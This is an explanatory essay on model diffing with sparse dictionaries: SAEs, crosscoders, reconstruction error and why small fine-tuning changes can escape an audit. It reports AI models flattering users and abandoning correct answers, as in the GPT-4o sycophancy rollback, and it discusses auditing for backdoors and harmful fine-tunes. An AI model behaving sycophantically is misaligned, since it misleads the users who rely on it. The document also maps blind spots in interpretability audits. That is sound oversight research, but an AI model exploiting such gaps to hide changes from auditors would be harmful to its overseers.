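# How small fine-tuning changes can be lost in a sparse dictionary's reconstruction error

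## Sparse dictionaries, their errors and the comparison of two models

Model diffing is the study of how two neural networks differ internally. Usually the two are the same language model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general predictor of text into an assistant or gives it a new skill or habit. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect its changes to be limited in scope and easier to understand than the whole model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea of model diffing to a team at OpenAI in 2018 and liken it to code review, where a programmer reads only what has changed since the last version. Researchers often compare the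 models using a sparse dictionary, which is a learned set of directions. At any moment, a few of these directions add up to roughly the model's internal state. A change made by fine-tuning may be in the part of the state that this sum leaves out.

Suppose a developer has a chat model that flatters its users by praising weak business plans and dropping correct answers when someone pushes back. The developer fine-tunes it on conversations in which the assistant disagrees when it should, and in later tests most of the flattery is gone. An auditor then compares the original and fine-tuned models with a sparse dictionary. The entries that changed seem to concern hedging, reply length and apologies, and none has any visible connection with seeking approval. The auditor has to decide why. Fine-tuning may have altered only the wording of replies, leaving whatever produced the flattery in place, and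 the flattery could return in conversations unlike the training ones. That would be a reason to hold the model back. Or fine-tuning may have altered whatever produced the flattery, but the dictionary could not show the change.

The case is invented, but *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) did something close to it. It fine-tuned two of Google's open Gemma 2 models to reduce sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement. Another model, Gemini, first answered each question from collections such as ELI5 and AskHistorians both with and without a user's false belief in the prompt. The Gemma models were then trained to give the answer Gemini gave without the false belief, even when their own prompt included it. The study used ready-made dictionaries to examine the models' internals.

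Researchers who build tools for comparing models have cited OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, as a reason for wanting them. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Offline evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy. Because behavioural tests cover only what somebody thought to test, comparing the two models' internals could in principle reveal a change that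 nobody was looking for, although whether it would have caught this one is a guess.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a vector (a long list of numbers) through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation, written x, is the model's vector for one token at one layer. Researchers also take activations from the parts inside a layer, before their output is added to the total, but most of the comparisons discussed here use the residual stream.

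The individual numbers in x usually mean little on their own. The working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that concepts correspond to directions and an activation is the sum of the directions for the concepts it represents. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might include directions for "country", "North America", "noun" and "starts with C". A model can represent more concepts than x has numbers because the directions only need to be nearly perpendicular.

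A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover such directions from a large sample of activations. It works in two steps. Its encoder turns the activation into a list of strengths z, one for each entry in the dictionary:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a learned matrix, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the entries that remain, each multiplied by its strength:

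x̂ = b_dec + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m

Each entry, with its direction d_j and its strength z_j, is a latent. Older papers call these entries "features", but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use that word for the human concept that a latent may or may not match. The SAE learns its latents without labels, and people name them afterwards, typically by reading the texts on which a latent's strength is high. An auditor's finding of "no latent connected with seeking approval" therefore depends partly on those names.

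What the decoder fails to reproduce is the reconstruction error:

e = x − x̂

Training pushes the average squared length of e down. To make the result comparable between models and layers, researchers divide it by the variance of the activations, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

where E is an average over tokens and μ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than answering with the mean every time. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, point out that FVU measures only the fit to the activations. It takes no account of how much the error matters for what the model does next. They also list as an open problem how much SAEs miss and what the omissions cost in practice. The unexplained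 variance has acquired the name "dark matter", and Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, treat it as an object of study in its own right, with a structure that is some way from random noise.

### L0 and the sparsity rules

If an SAE could use all its latents at once, training would do little to make them meaningful. Designers therefore limit L0, the average number of latents with non-zero strength per token. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have from about 16,000 to about a million latents, with a target L0 between 10 and 150, so each SAE describes an activation with a tiny fraction of its latents.

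Three rules for enforcing the limit are common.

The L1 penalty is the oldest of these rules. It adds a term proportional to the sum of the strengths to the training loss, so activating a latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the error by more than it raises the penalty. But the penalty applies to large strengths as well as superfluous ones. An SAE trained this way therefore underestimates the strengths of its latents, which harms the reconstruction, as *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) notes in comparing the rules.

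TopK drops the penalty and keeps the k largest strengths for each token. BatchTopK instead keeps the n × k largest strengths across a batch of n tokens, so it can keep more latents for a complicated token than for a plain one. After training, researchers usually replace this batch-wide selection with one fixed threshold, so that the description of a token doesn't depend on which other tokens are in its batch.

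In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold. Strengths above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. The loss penalises the number of active latents but not their strength. Designers cannot set L0 directly, so they have to tune the weight of this penalty until L0 reaches the value they want. McDougall and colleagues make this easier by penalising the distance between L0 and a chosen target.

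The choice of L0 affects which directions the latents learn, as well as the size of the error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations out of 50 known directions, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE with L0 set to 5. Its mean squared error was 2.73, while a dictionary made of the 50 true directions, held to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. The trained SAE achieved its lower error by blending directions that tend to occur together, so its latents matched the true directions poorly. They also conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0, but this relies on an indirect measure, because nobody knows the true directions in a real language model. The toy result still shows that a low FVU does not guarantee correct latents. An auditor looking for approval-seeking might find it spread across several latents with other names.

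### Three ways to compare two models

Comparing two models takes a little more notation. Let x_b be the activation of the model before fine-tuning and x_f the activation of the model after it, at the same layer and on the same token of the same text. Both models read one fixed text, since the activations would not line up if each wrote its own reply. The approximations are x̂_b and x̂_f, and the errors e_b and e_f. The activation difference is

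δ = x_f − x_b

Each activation is an approximation plus an error, so when a dictionary reconstructs both models, δ splits exactly in two:

δ = (x̂_f − x̂_b) + (e_f − e_b)

An auditor who inspects latents sees only x̂_f − x̂_b. Researchers obtain their latents in three main ways.

The simplest method is to train an SAE on the model before fine-tuning and then apply it to both models. The auditor runs the same conversations through each model, encodes both sets of activations and lists the latents whose strengths differ. Lindsey and colleagues say this shows how the fine-tuned model uses existing abstractions in new contexts, and they cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on a base model mostly transferred to its fine-tuned version. The method can find the kind of latent the auditor wants. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) applied the pre-trained model's SAE to the pre-trained and instruction-tuned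 versions of two open models, and identified a sycophancy latent shared by both versions at layer 25 of Gemma 2 9B and layer 31 of Llama 3.1 8B. However, the paper was looking for something the two versions had in common, and full instruction tuning is a much bigger intervention than training against flattery.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models. Its encoder takes x_b and x_f together and produces a single list of strengths. Its decoder has two directions for every latent, d_j^b for rebuilding x_b and d_j^f for rebuilding x_f. Since both reconstructions use the same strengths, any difference between the models has to appear in the directions (or in the two constant offsets). The usual measure compares the lengths of the two directions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the latent has a direction only in the model before fine-tuning, 0.5 means the lengths are equal, and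 1 means it has a direction only in the model after fine-tuning. The auditor in the flattery case would look near 0 for something that fine-tuning removed and near 1 for something it added. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and found between four and five thousand latents specific to each, most of which they could not readily interpret. Whether latents come out as specific to one model partly depends on the form of the L1 penalty. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that adding up the lengths of the two directions separately encourages such latents, while treating the pair as one long vector does not produce them.

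The third way is to train an SAE on δ itself. Subtraction cancels whatever the two models have in common on a token, so the whole dictionary is available for describing the change. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) applied both tools to SmolLM2-360M, a small model whose activations have 960 numbers each. The crosscoder therefore takes in 1,920 numbers per token, and the difference SAE takes in 960. The difference SAE outputs an approximation δ̂, and its error is δ − δ̂. Each of its latents describes a shift between the models, unlike the latents of an ordinary SAE. Strengths cannot be negative, so a rise and a fall along the same direction will generally take two latents. An auditor would hope to find a latent that is active where the old model was about to flatter and the new one is not.

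*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoder training objectives are not sensitive enough to recover subtle shifts from fine-tuning. The researchers are proposing a replacement, so they have an interest in the claim. The broader hypothesis, for all kinds of sparse dictionaries, is that a fine-tuning change can be large enough to alter what a model does but small enough, relative to everything else in its activations, to fall mostly or entirely into the reconstruction error. If that happens often, a comparison that shows no relevant latent is weak evidence that no relevant change took place.

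## What the reconstruction error consists of

An auditor's chance of recovering a fine-tuning change lost in the reconstruction error depends on what the error consists of. If the error is full of concepts that the dictionary had no room for, a bigger dictionary or more suitable training text should capture some of them. If the error is noise, or structure that no sparse sum of directions can express, a bigger dictionary will not help much.

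The term "dark matter" originally referred to concepts that an SAE had missed. Chris Olah introduced it in a short essay in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024). His team had trained an SAE that found 13 million features in Claude, including some for individual San Francisco neighbourhoods. Claude could also answer questions about the city's street intersections and small coffee shops, and Olah guessed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places. This suggested that Claude had at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found, with the additional ones much rarer in the training text. He thought these rare features might be the vast majority, and that without a large gain in efficiency it might be effectively impossible to find those below some frequency.

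Olah was counting features, not measuring unexplained variance. Omitting a feature that is active on one token in ten million adds almost nothing to the average error, so an SAE could have a very low FVU and still lack millions of the features Olah had in mind.

### A floor under the error

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured how the error falls as an SAE grows. Working at OpenAI, they trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and on models of the GPT-4 family, the largest with 16 million latents. A plain power law, in which each doubling of size cuts the error by the same proportion, would eventually take the error to zero. Their curves fitted substantially better with a constant added:

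error = α n^β + c

Here n is the number of latents, β is negative and c is the part that remains however large n becomes. For GPT-4 they also fitted the effect of k, the number of latents active on each token:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The second term doesn't contain n, the number of latents, so it is a floor that adding latents can't lower. The floor is about 0.20 at k = 32 and about 0.16 at k = 512. The first term shrinks slowly as n grows, and halving it at k = 32 takes about seventy times as many latents. Extrapolating the formula to 16 million latents at k = 32 gives a total FVU of about 0.30, and the floor is two thirds of that.

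Gao and colleagues were unsure whether the reconstruction error should have a floor. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, with unstructured noise as the extreme case because it is very hard for an SAE to model.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also reports how much reconstruction error degrades the model. When GPT-4's activations were replaced with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. A more common measure compares the damage with that from setting the activations to zero, and the same SAE scored 98.2%, where 100% means no damage. An auditor who saw only this score might conclude that the reconstruction misses very little.

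### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues studied the unexplained part by trying to predict it from the activation itself. They used 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They dropped about the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted their regressions on 150,000 of these and scored them on the other 97,000.

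The first regression predicts only the size of the error:

‖e‖² ≈ a · x

where a is a single learned vector. It accounted for between 70% and 95% of the variance in the squared error length. This is what one would expect if the error were mostly a sum of nearly perpendicular directions that the SAE had not learned. Each direction present in x would add its own squared strength to ‖e‖², and a vector a that combined all of them, each weighted by its typical strength, would read off the total. If the directions are exactly perpendicular and each is either absent or present at one fixed strength, the prediction is perfect.

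The second regression predicts the error vector itself:

e ≈ Bx

where B is a learned matrix. Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and the remainder, e − Bx, the nonlinear error. The linear error accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. One dull explanation would be that reconstructions come out too short. Those of the Gemma SAEs are about 10% shorter than the activations, and B could predict the shortfall by returning a small multiple of x. But then Bx would point in the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the measured similarity was about 0.5.

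The linear and nonlinear parts of the error change differently as the SAE gets wider. The linear share falls, as expected if wider SAEs learn directions that narrower ones leave in the error. The researchers measured the nonlinear part with a nonlinear FVU, which they defined as the share of the variance in x that the reconstruction and Bx together fail to explain. At a fixed L0, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant across a wide range of SAE widths at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. It fell somewhat with width at the other layers they examined, but there were too few SAEs at those layers to be sure. Raising L0 lowered it at every layer. At layer 20 of the 9B model, their fitted curve for the total FVU levels off above the nonlinear FVU, so some linear error would remain even in an extremely wide SAE.

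To explain this pattern, Engels and colleagues suppose that an activation is a sparse sum of directions plus a dense component that no small set of directions can represent. The SAE learns the most common directions and makes some mistakes in doing so. This gives the error three ingredients:

e = absent directions + dense component + introduced error

Absent directions are those the SAE has not learned. Introduced error comes from latents that point slightly the wrong way or have the wrong strength. Because the encoder is a nonlinear function of the activation x, a linear map of x should have trouble predicting introduced error. One hypothesis is that the linear error, the part such a map can predict, consists mostly of absent directions and the dense component, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced.

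The researchers tested whether the regression could separate the components of the error by using activations whose contents they knew. An SAE's output is a sparse sum of known directions, so they passed it through the SAE again as if it were an activation. They hid some latents to imitate absent directions, added noise to the input to imitate the dense component, and added noise to the output to imitate introduced error. The estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the output noise. The method did not work on artificial activations built from random directions. Even without noise, the variance explained by the reconstruction and the regression together fell and then rose as they hid more directions, when it should have stayed level. The hypothesis therefore depends on the true directions in a language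 model resembling an SAE's latents, which nobody can check directly.

A more direct test was to train a new SAE on each kind of error. The errors came from an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. The new SAE for the linear error left about 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear error left about 59%. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote an explanation for each of 1,000 latents from each new SAE and used it to predict which texts would activate the latent. These predictions scored about five percentage points higher for latents from the linear error.

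Both differences are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but they are small. An SAE that leaves 54% of its target unexplained is also a poor one. It would probably have done better if the linear error consisted of clean directions that an SAE with more capacity could learn, so the dense component may make up much of the linear error.

In the last test, Engels and colleagues ran the 9B model on reconstructions, added back either the linear or the nonlinear error, and measured how much of the lost predictive accuracy returned. Each part restored accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have restored slightly more than its share. An auditor therefore cannot dismiss the nonlinear error as harmless, even if it consists mostly of the SAE's own mistakes.

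They also tried to shrink the nonlinear error by keeping the SAE's directions and using a slower search to choose better strengths. This cut the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. Using a larger SAE mostly did not change which tokens were hard to reconstruct. An auditor who switches to a wider dictionary because the first one reconstructed certain conversations badly should therefore expect the same problem with many of them.

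### Whether SAE errors do unusual harm

Some researchers suspected that SAE errors affected the model's output more than their size suggested. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the original. For each replacement, he measured the KL divergence between the normal next-token probabilities and the new ones. In the residual stream, it was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high for the reconstructions as for the random points. He took this as a sign that SAEs make systematic errors and may be missing important parts of what the model represents.

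The comparison depends on how the random points are chosen. Gurnee's were equally likely to lie in any direction, but real activations vary far more along some directions than others. A step in an arbitrary direction may therefore have little effect because the model makes little use of that direction. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel instead drew random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. They found that steps towards these had a much larger effect than steps in arbitrary directions, and concluded that arbitrary directions were a poor baseline. However, they did not rerun Gurnee's test on SAE errors.

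Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran Gurnee's experiment after finding a flaw in the newer baseline as well. A step from the current activation towards another one also subtracts part of the current activation, which has a large effect of its own and isn't necessarily part of an SAE error. They therefore added the difference between two unrelated activations to the current one instead. Gurnee's result held up against arbitrary directions. The new baseline's average KL divergence was generally closer to that of the SAE reconstructions, and at layer 6 the two were nearly the same, but the match varied considerably from layer to layer, which they left unexplained. Engels and colleagues write that the effect disappears with a better baseline, which is a somewhat stronger claim than the data support.

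Even when an SAE error disturbs the model only as much as a same-sized difference between two activations, this gives an auditor little reassurance. If activations are sums of concept directions, that difference is a mixture of real concepts, some added and some removed. An error that matches its effect disturbs the model considerably more than arbitrary noise of the same size would.

In newer kinds of SAE, the size of an error is less closely related to its harm. *ReSAE* (2026) first removes the part of a layer's activation that a linear map can predict and trains the SAE on the rest. On Pythia-1.4B, the full reconstructions explained between 78% and 86% of the variance, less than those of ordinary SAEs. Yet when the researchers replaced the activations of several layers at once, the model predicted text better with the *ReSAE* reconstructions than with the ordinary ones. The error in *ScopeSAE*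 (2026) is at right angles to the prediction gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation alters the prediction loss fastest. The model predicted text slightly better with the *ScopeSAE* reconstructions than with the original activations.

Engels and colleagues divided the errors of ordinary SAEs into parts and found that the parts did harm in proportion to their size. Neither result contradicts that, but the two results do mean that FVU is a bad basis for comparing SAEs of different designs. An error that doesn't harm average prediction can still contain information. A habit that appears in one conversation in a thousand hardly affects average loss, so an SAE that discards whatever doesn't help prediction might discard the habit.

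### What later work makes of the two parts

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the view that much of the linear error consists of directions an SAE could have learned. It trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone and repeated Engels and colleagues' regression on the SAEs' errors. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. The Gemma Scope errors still had substantial linear structure. Clinical concepts that are rare in general text are common in clinical text, so an SAE trained only on clinical text is more likely to learn latents for them.

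A cheaper option is to keep the general SAE and train a second one on its errors. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) does this for a chosen domain and adds the two outputs together:

x ≈ x̂ + ê

where ê is the second SAE's approximation of e. The original latents keep their meanings, and the new ones can only describe what the old dictionary left out. For someone auditing flattery, the domain would presumably be conversations in which users seek praise or push back on correct answers.

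The nonlinear part is harder to explain. It need not mean that the model represents some concepts nonlinearly, since every concept in the toy experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso was linear. Introduced error can arise in the same way, when L0 is too low.

Another proposed cause is the shape of the activations. Some concepts, such as a position in the week or a point on a scale, may need more than one dimension, and their activations then form a curved line or surface called a manifold. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines whether manifolds could make SAEs scale badly and add to the dark matter. It uses a mathematical model in which a network divides its capacity between manifolds. An SAE might use so many latents to fit a common manifold more closely that too few are left for rarer concepts, and the dictionary would then lack directions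 for some of them.

*The Geometric Wall* (2026) connects the error floor that Gao and colleagues found with shape. SAE error varies sharply between layers, in ways that a formula fitted at a single layer cannot explain. The researchers made 150 artificial manifolds and varied their dimension and curvature separately. Dimension determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature determined how much error was left at the largest size they trained. This is plausible because a few straight directions can follow a curved surface closely only over a short stretch. At six layers of a Gemma model with enough SAEs to estimate a floor, the floors followed the order that the geometry predicted. If this is right, part of the constant term is structure rather than noise, and its size depends on the layer. But the evidence from real models is limited, since six floors in the right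 order could have other explanations.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors* examines what the reconstruction error does inside Gemma 2 2B, using sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". Earlier work had traced how the model does this as a network of SAE latents, with an extra node at each point for the reconstruction error. In the experiments, removing the residual-stream error nodes completely destroyed performance on the task, and restoring a narrow group of latents in later layers completely repaired it. The researchers suggest that the errors may hold intermediate steps from which the model computes those later latents.

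A reader of the post suggested that removing the error might simply leave activations unlike any that the later layers normally receive, so that those layers stop working properly. In that case, the nonlinear error would account for the damage. If the linear error accounted for it instead, the errors might hold weak representations that need several dimensions. An SAE has little reason to learn these, because they take up several latents and reduce the error only slightly. One result suggests that the errors do hold real content: when the researchers inserted error nodes from a sentence with the other subject, the model shifted towards the other verb form. They call their results preliminary, and they had not yet separated the linear error from the nonlinear error.

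### If a fine-tuning change falls into the error

If training against flattery changed the model along a direction that the dictionary has no latent for, the change is in the linear error, and the auditor has a reasonable chance of recovering it. A wider SAE might learn the direction. But if the direction is as rare as the coffee shops in Olah's example, it would be better to train an SAE on conversations where flattery is common, or to fit a second SAE to the first one's errors on those conversations. A null result from the first dictionary is least informative in these cases, because an SAE trained on the right text could have learned the missing latent.

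A change in the dense component would require different tools, because no small set of latents can represent it and training more SAEs would mostly not help. According to Engels and colleagues, however, a good part of the dense component is still a linear function of the activation, so a method that works directly on the activations could detect the change without identifying any latents.

A change is least likely to be recovered if it ends up in the nonlinear error. The SAE creates some of this error. A slight shift in the activation can push a latent across its threshold and alter the error abruptly, so a difference between e_b and e_f may be partly a by-product of the encoder. If the rest comes from curvature, a wider dictionary will recover it slowly or not at all. At the middle layers, the nonlinear FVU hardly changes with width, so finding nothing with a million latents would be little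 better evidence that this kind of change is absent than finding nothing with 16,000.

Engels and colleagues divided the errors of one model at a time, so their results don't establish how often fine-tuning changes fall in each part. The change in error, e_f − e_b, need not divide in the same proportions as e_b. Most of a model's error could be linear even if the small part altered by fine-tuning is not.

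## How a small fine-tuning change ends up in the error

Auditors usually judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs each model. A comparison depends on how well it reconstructs the difference between the two models, and a dictionary can do the first well and the second badly. The activation difference δ is the change in the reconstruction plus the change in the error:

δ = (x̂_f − x̂_b) + (e_f − e_b)

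This holds for any dictionary, because the error is by definition whatever the reconstruction leaves out. The change in the reconstruction may account for all of δ or none of it. It may also be larger than δ, in which case the change in the error cancels the excess.

Small errors do put a ceiling on the change in the error:

√E‖e_f − e_b‖² ≤ √E‖e_f‖² + √E‖e_b‖²

The ceiling is too high to be useful when δ is small. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 and the dictionary leaves 20 of it unexplained in each model. The FVU is then 0.200, close to the floor that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 with 32 active latents. A typical error has length √20, or about 4.5, and the ceiling is about 8.9. If δ has a variance of 1, its typical length is 1, so the dictionary could miss all of it without exceeding the ceiling. The FVU of both models would have to be about 0.00125 or lower to guarantee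 that the dictionary captures at least half of δ's variance.

In practice e_f and e_b partly cancel, since the two activations are nearly the same. But if the two errors have correlation ρ, the average squared size of their difference is 40(1 − ρ), which is less than 1 only when ρ is above 0.975.

### A missed change barely alters the FVU

Now suppose that δ averages zero and is uncorrelated with the rest of the activation, and that the dictionary misses it entirely. The reconstruction x̂_f is then the same as x̂_b, and the whole change is in the error:

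e_f = e_b + δ

Because δ is uncorrelated with everything else, its variance simply adds to the other variances. The variance of the activations goes from 100 to 101 and the error from 20 to 21:

FVU_f = 21 / 101 ≈ 0.208

A dictionary that captured δ perfectly would have an FVU of 20/101, or about 0.198. Its captured share, the fraction of δ's average squared size that the dictionary reproduces, would be 1. A dictionary that captured none of δ would have a captured share of 0, but its FVU would differ by only 0.01.

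Ordinary design choices alter the FVU by more than that. *Delta-Crosscoder* compares crosscoders on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on bad advice about extreme sports, finance or medicine. Increasing the number of active latents in a BatchTopK crosscoder from 200 to 400 raised the explained variance from 79.3% to 81.6%, but the 400-latent crosscoder didn't find a latent behind the harmful behaviour in any of the three models. The paper's own design found one in all three, although it explained slightly less of the variance than the 400-latent crosscoder (80.1% to 80.5%). To count as a success, a latent had to change the behaviour when its direction was added to the activations while the model ran (steering), and the texts that activated it most strongly had to fit the behaviour.

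### Encoders trained before fine-tuning

When an auditor applies the original model's SAE to both models, the encoder is frozen. Before the sparsity rule applies, latent j has the value

p_j = w_j · (x − b_dec) + b_j

where w_j is the latent's row of the encoder matrix. Fine-tuning changes this value by w_j · δ. As long as no latent switches on or off, the change in the reconstruction is a sum over the active latents only:

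x̂_f − x̂_b = Σ (w_j · δ) d_j

An inactive latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, even if it points in the right direction. Suppose the auditor's SAE has a latent for seeking approval with a threshold of 5. On some token, its value is 2 in the original model and 3 in the fine-tuned one. Both values are below the threshold, so its strength is zero in both models and the change ends up in the error. Near the threshold, the reconstruction can instead change by far more than the activation does. If the latent's value falls from 5.1 to 4.9, its strength drops from 5.1 to zero.

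The other possibility is that no active latent points along the change. With 100 latents active, the change in the reconstruction lies within a space of at most 100 dimensions, while an activation in Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120. If δ pointed in a direction unrelated to the active latents, on average only about 2% of its squared length would lie in that space, and at least 98% would go into the error. This is close to the worst case, because fine-tuning changes are probably more closely related than that to what the model already represents.

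### Dictionaries trained on both models

A crosscoder can in principle learn a new direction for the change, because its training includes the fine-tuned model. Its loss adds up the squared errors for both models. In the example, the two models have a total variance of about 200, and learning δ would reduce the error by 1 unit, or about 0.5% of that total.

Training would normally learn a latent for δ even if it reduced the loss only slightly, but only a fixed number of latents can be active on each token, so this one would have to displace another. Suppose that 100 active latents explain 160 of the 200 units, an average of 1.6 each. A latent for δ would be active on every token and explain at most 1 unit. That is below the average, but the new latent only has to explain more than the least useful one. If the weakest of the 100 explains 0.3 units, replacing it with a latent for δ would reduce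 the loss by up to 0.7.

However, the selection rule makes this replacement harder. The BatchTopK crosscoder of Minder and colleagues ranks latents by their strength multiplied by the sum of their two direction lengths, one for each model. Suppose all directions are perpendicular. A latent for δ that adds a vector of length 1 to the fine-tuned model's reconstruction alone scores 1 and reduces the squared error by 1. A shared latent that adds a vector of length 0.5 to each reconstruction also scores 1, but it reduces the squared error by only 0.25 per model, or 0.5 in total. A shared latent can therefore outrank the latent for δ while reducing the error by little more than half as much. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, and a weak latent can fall below that too.

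*Delta-Crosscoder* gives a similar explanation for why standard crosscoders fail after narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specific set of texts. Changes that are rare and contribute little to the loss seldom get one of the limited places. But its results suggest that a shortage of places is only part of the problem. Across ten fine-tuned models, the crosscoder with 400 places succeeded no more often than the one with 200. On the three Llama models, it failed to learn the change even though 30% to 34% of its latents were dead, meaning they had not been active for ten million tokens. The paper attributes the failure to the joint loss, which favours what the two models share, and adds a separate loss term for δ to counter this.

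The L1 penalty discards small contributions more directly. Take a single latent whose true contribution to an activation has length a, and let s be the strength that training gives it. Training minimises

(a − s)² + λs

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at s = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 2, a contribution of 10 shrinks to 9 and a contribution of 1 disappears. Whatever the penalty removes goes into the error.

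In a crosscoder, the L1 penalty can also create a false difference between the models. If both models represent a concept but the original represents it more weakly, the penalty can shrink the original model's direction to zero, which Minder and colleagues call Complete Shrinkage. The concept then looks new in the fine-tuned model, although it is still present in the original model's reconstruction error.

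### Small everywhere or large but rare

A change can contribute little to the average loss either because it is small or because it is rare. The change in the example has a typical length of 1 on every token. A change with length 5 on one token in a thousand, and absent elsewhere, would have an average squared length of 25/1,000, or 0.025, which is a fortieth of the example's.

The rare change is easy to detect where it occurs. Its squared length is 25, against an activation variance of 100, and a latent for it would save 25 units of error on that token, far more than an average place saves. But the latent is hard to learn if the change occurs too rarely in training. The *Delta-Crosscoder* dictionaries were trained on about 200 million tokens. In such a run, a change on one token in a thousand would occur 200,000 times, but a change on one token in ten million would occur only 20 times.

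Whether a dictionary captures a fine-tuning change depends on how often the changed behaviour occurs in its training text, which may have little to do with how often that behaviour matters to users. Web pages contain few conversations in which a user pushes back on a correct answer and an assistant gives way. A dictionary trained mostly on web pages would therefore be trained on few examples of a change made by training against flattery, however large the change is in those conversations. Adding such conversations to the training text makes this kind of change more prominent.

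If fine-tuning changes the activation only slightly on every token, the change δ is hard to detect on any single token because it is small beside the rest of the activation. Averaging δ over many tokens works better, since the parts that vary between tokens tend to cancel and a constant part remains. That average would hide a large but rare change, so an auditor who doesn't know which kind to expect needs to look for both.

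### How a small change can alter behaviour

A small change looks smaller when measured by variance than by length, because a variance ratio of 1 to 100 corresponds to a typical length ratio of 1 to 10. Such a change can also have a large effect if it repeats across tokens, accumulates across layers or lies in a direction to which later layers are sensitive.

The best evidence is for repetition across tokens. Many fine-tuning experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for selected weight matrices. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) put an adapter on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B. For one task, they trained the model to choose the risky option in invented scenarios, and it could then identify itself as risk-seeking. They recorded the vectors that the adapter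 added on 20 tokens each from a training example and a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors lay along the same line, including pairs with one vector from each text. The adapter had learned something close to a single steering direction, and a steering vector trained from scratch for the same task worked at least as well.

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested whether a recurring direction of this kind helps a fine-tuned model predict its fine-tuning documents. They fine-tuned three small models on documents containing false facts and averaged δ over the first few tokens of unrelated web texts. Then they ran the fine-tuned models on the fine-tuning documents and, at every token, replaced the activation's component along the average δ with the original model's component.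 This made the models clearly worse at predicting the documents, while the same replacement along differences between unrelated activations generally had little effect. On ordinary web text, replacing the component along the average δ improved the predictions of two of the three models, so the researchers regard the direction as a form of overfitting.

This may make constant changes look more common than they are in ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers added one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents, the traces became much weaker. In Llama 3.2 1B they fell to the baseline, though the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left few traces or none. A developer who trains against flattery on varied conversations may therefore produce a change that depends much more on context.

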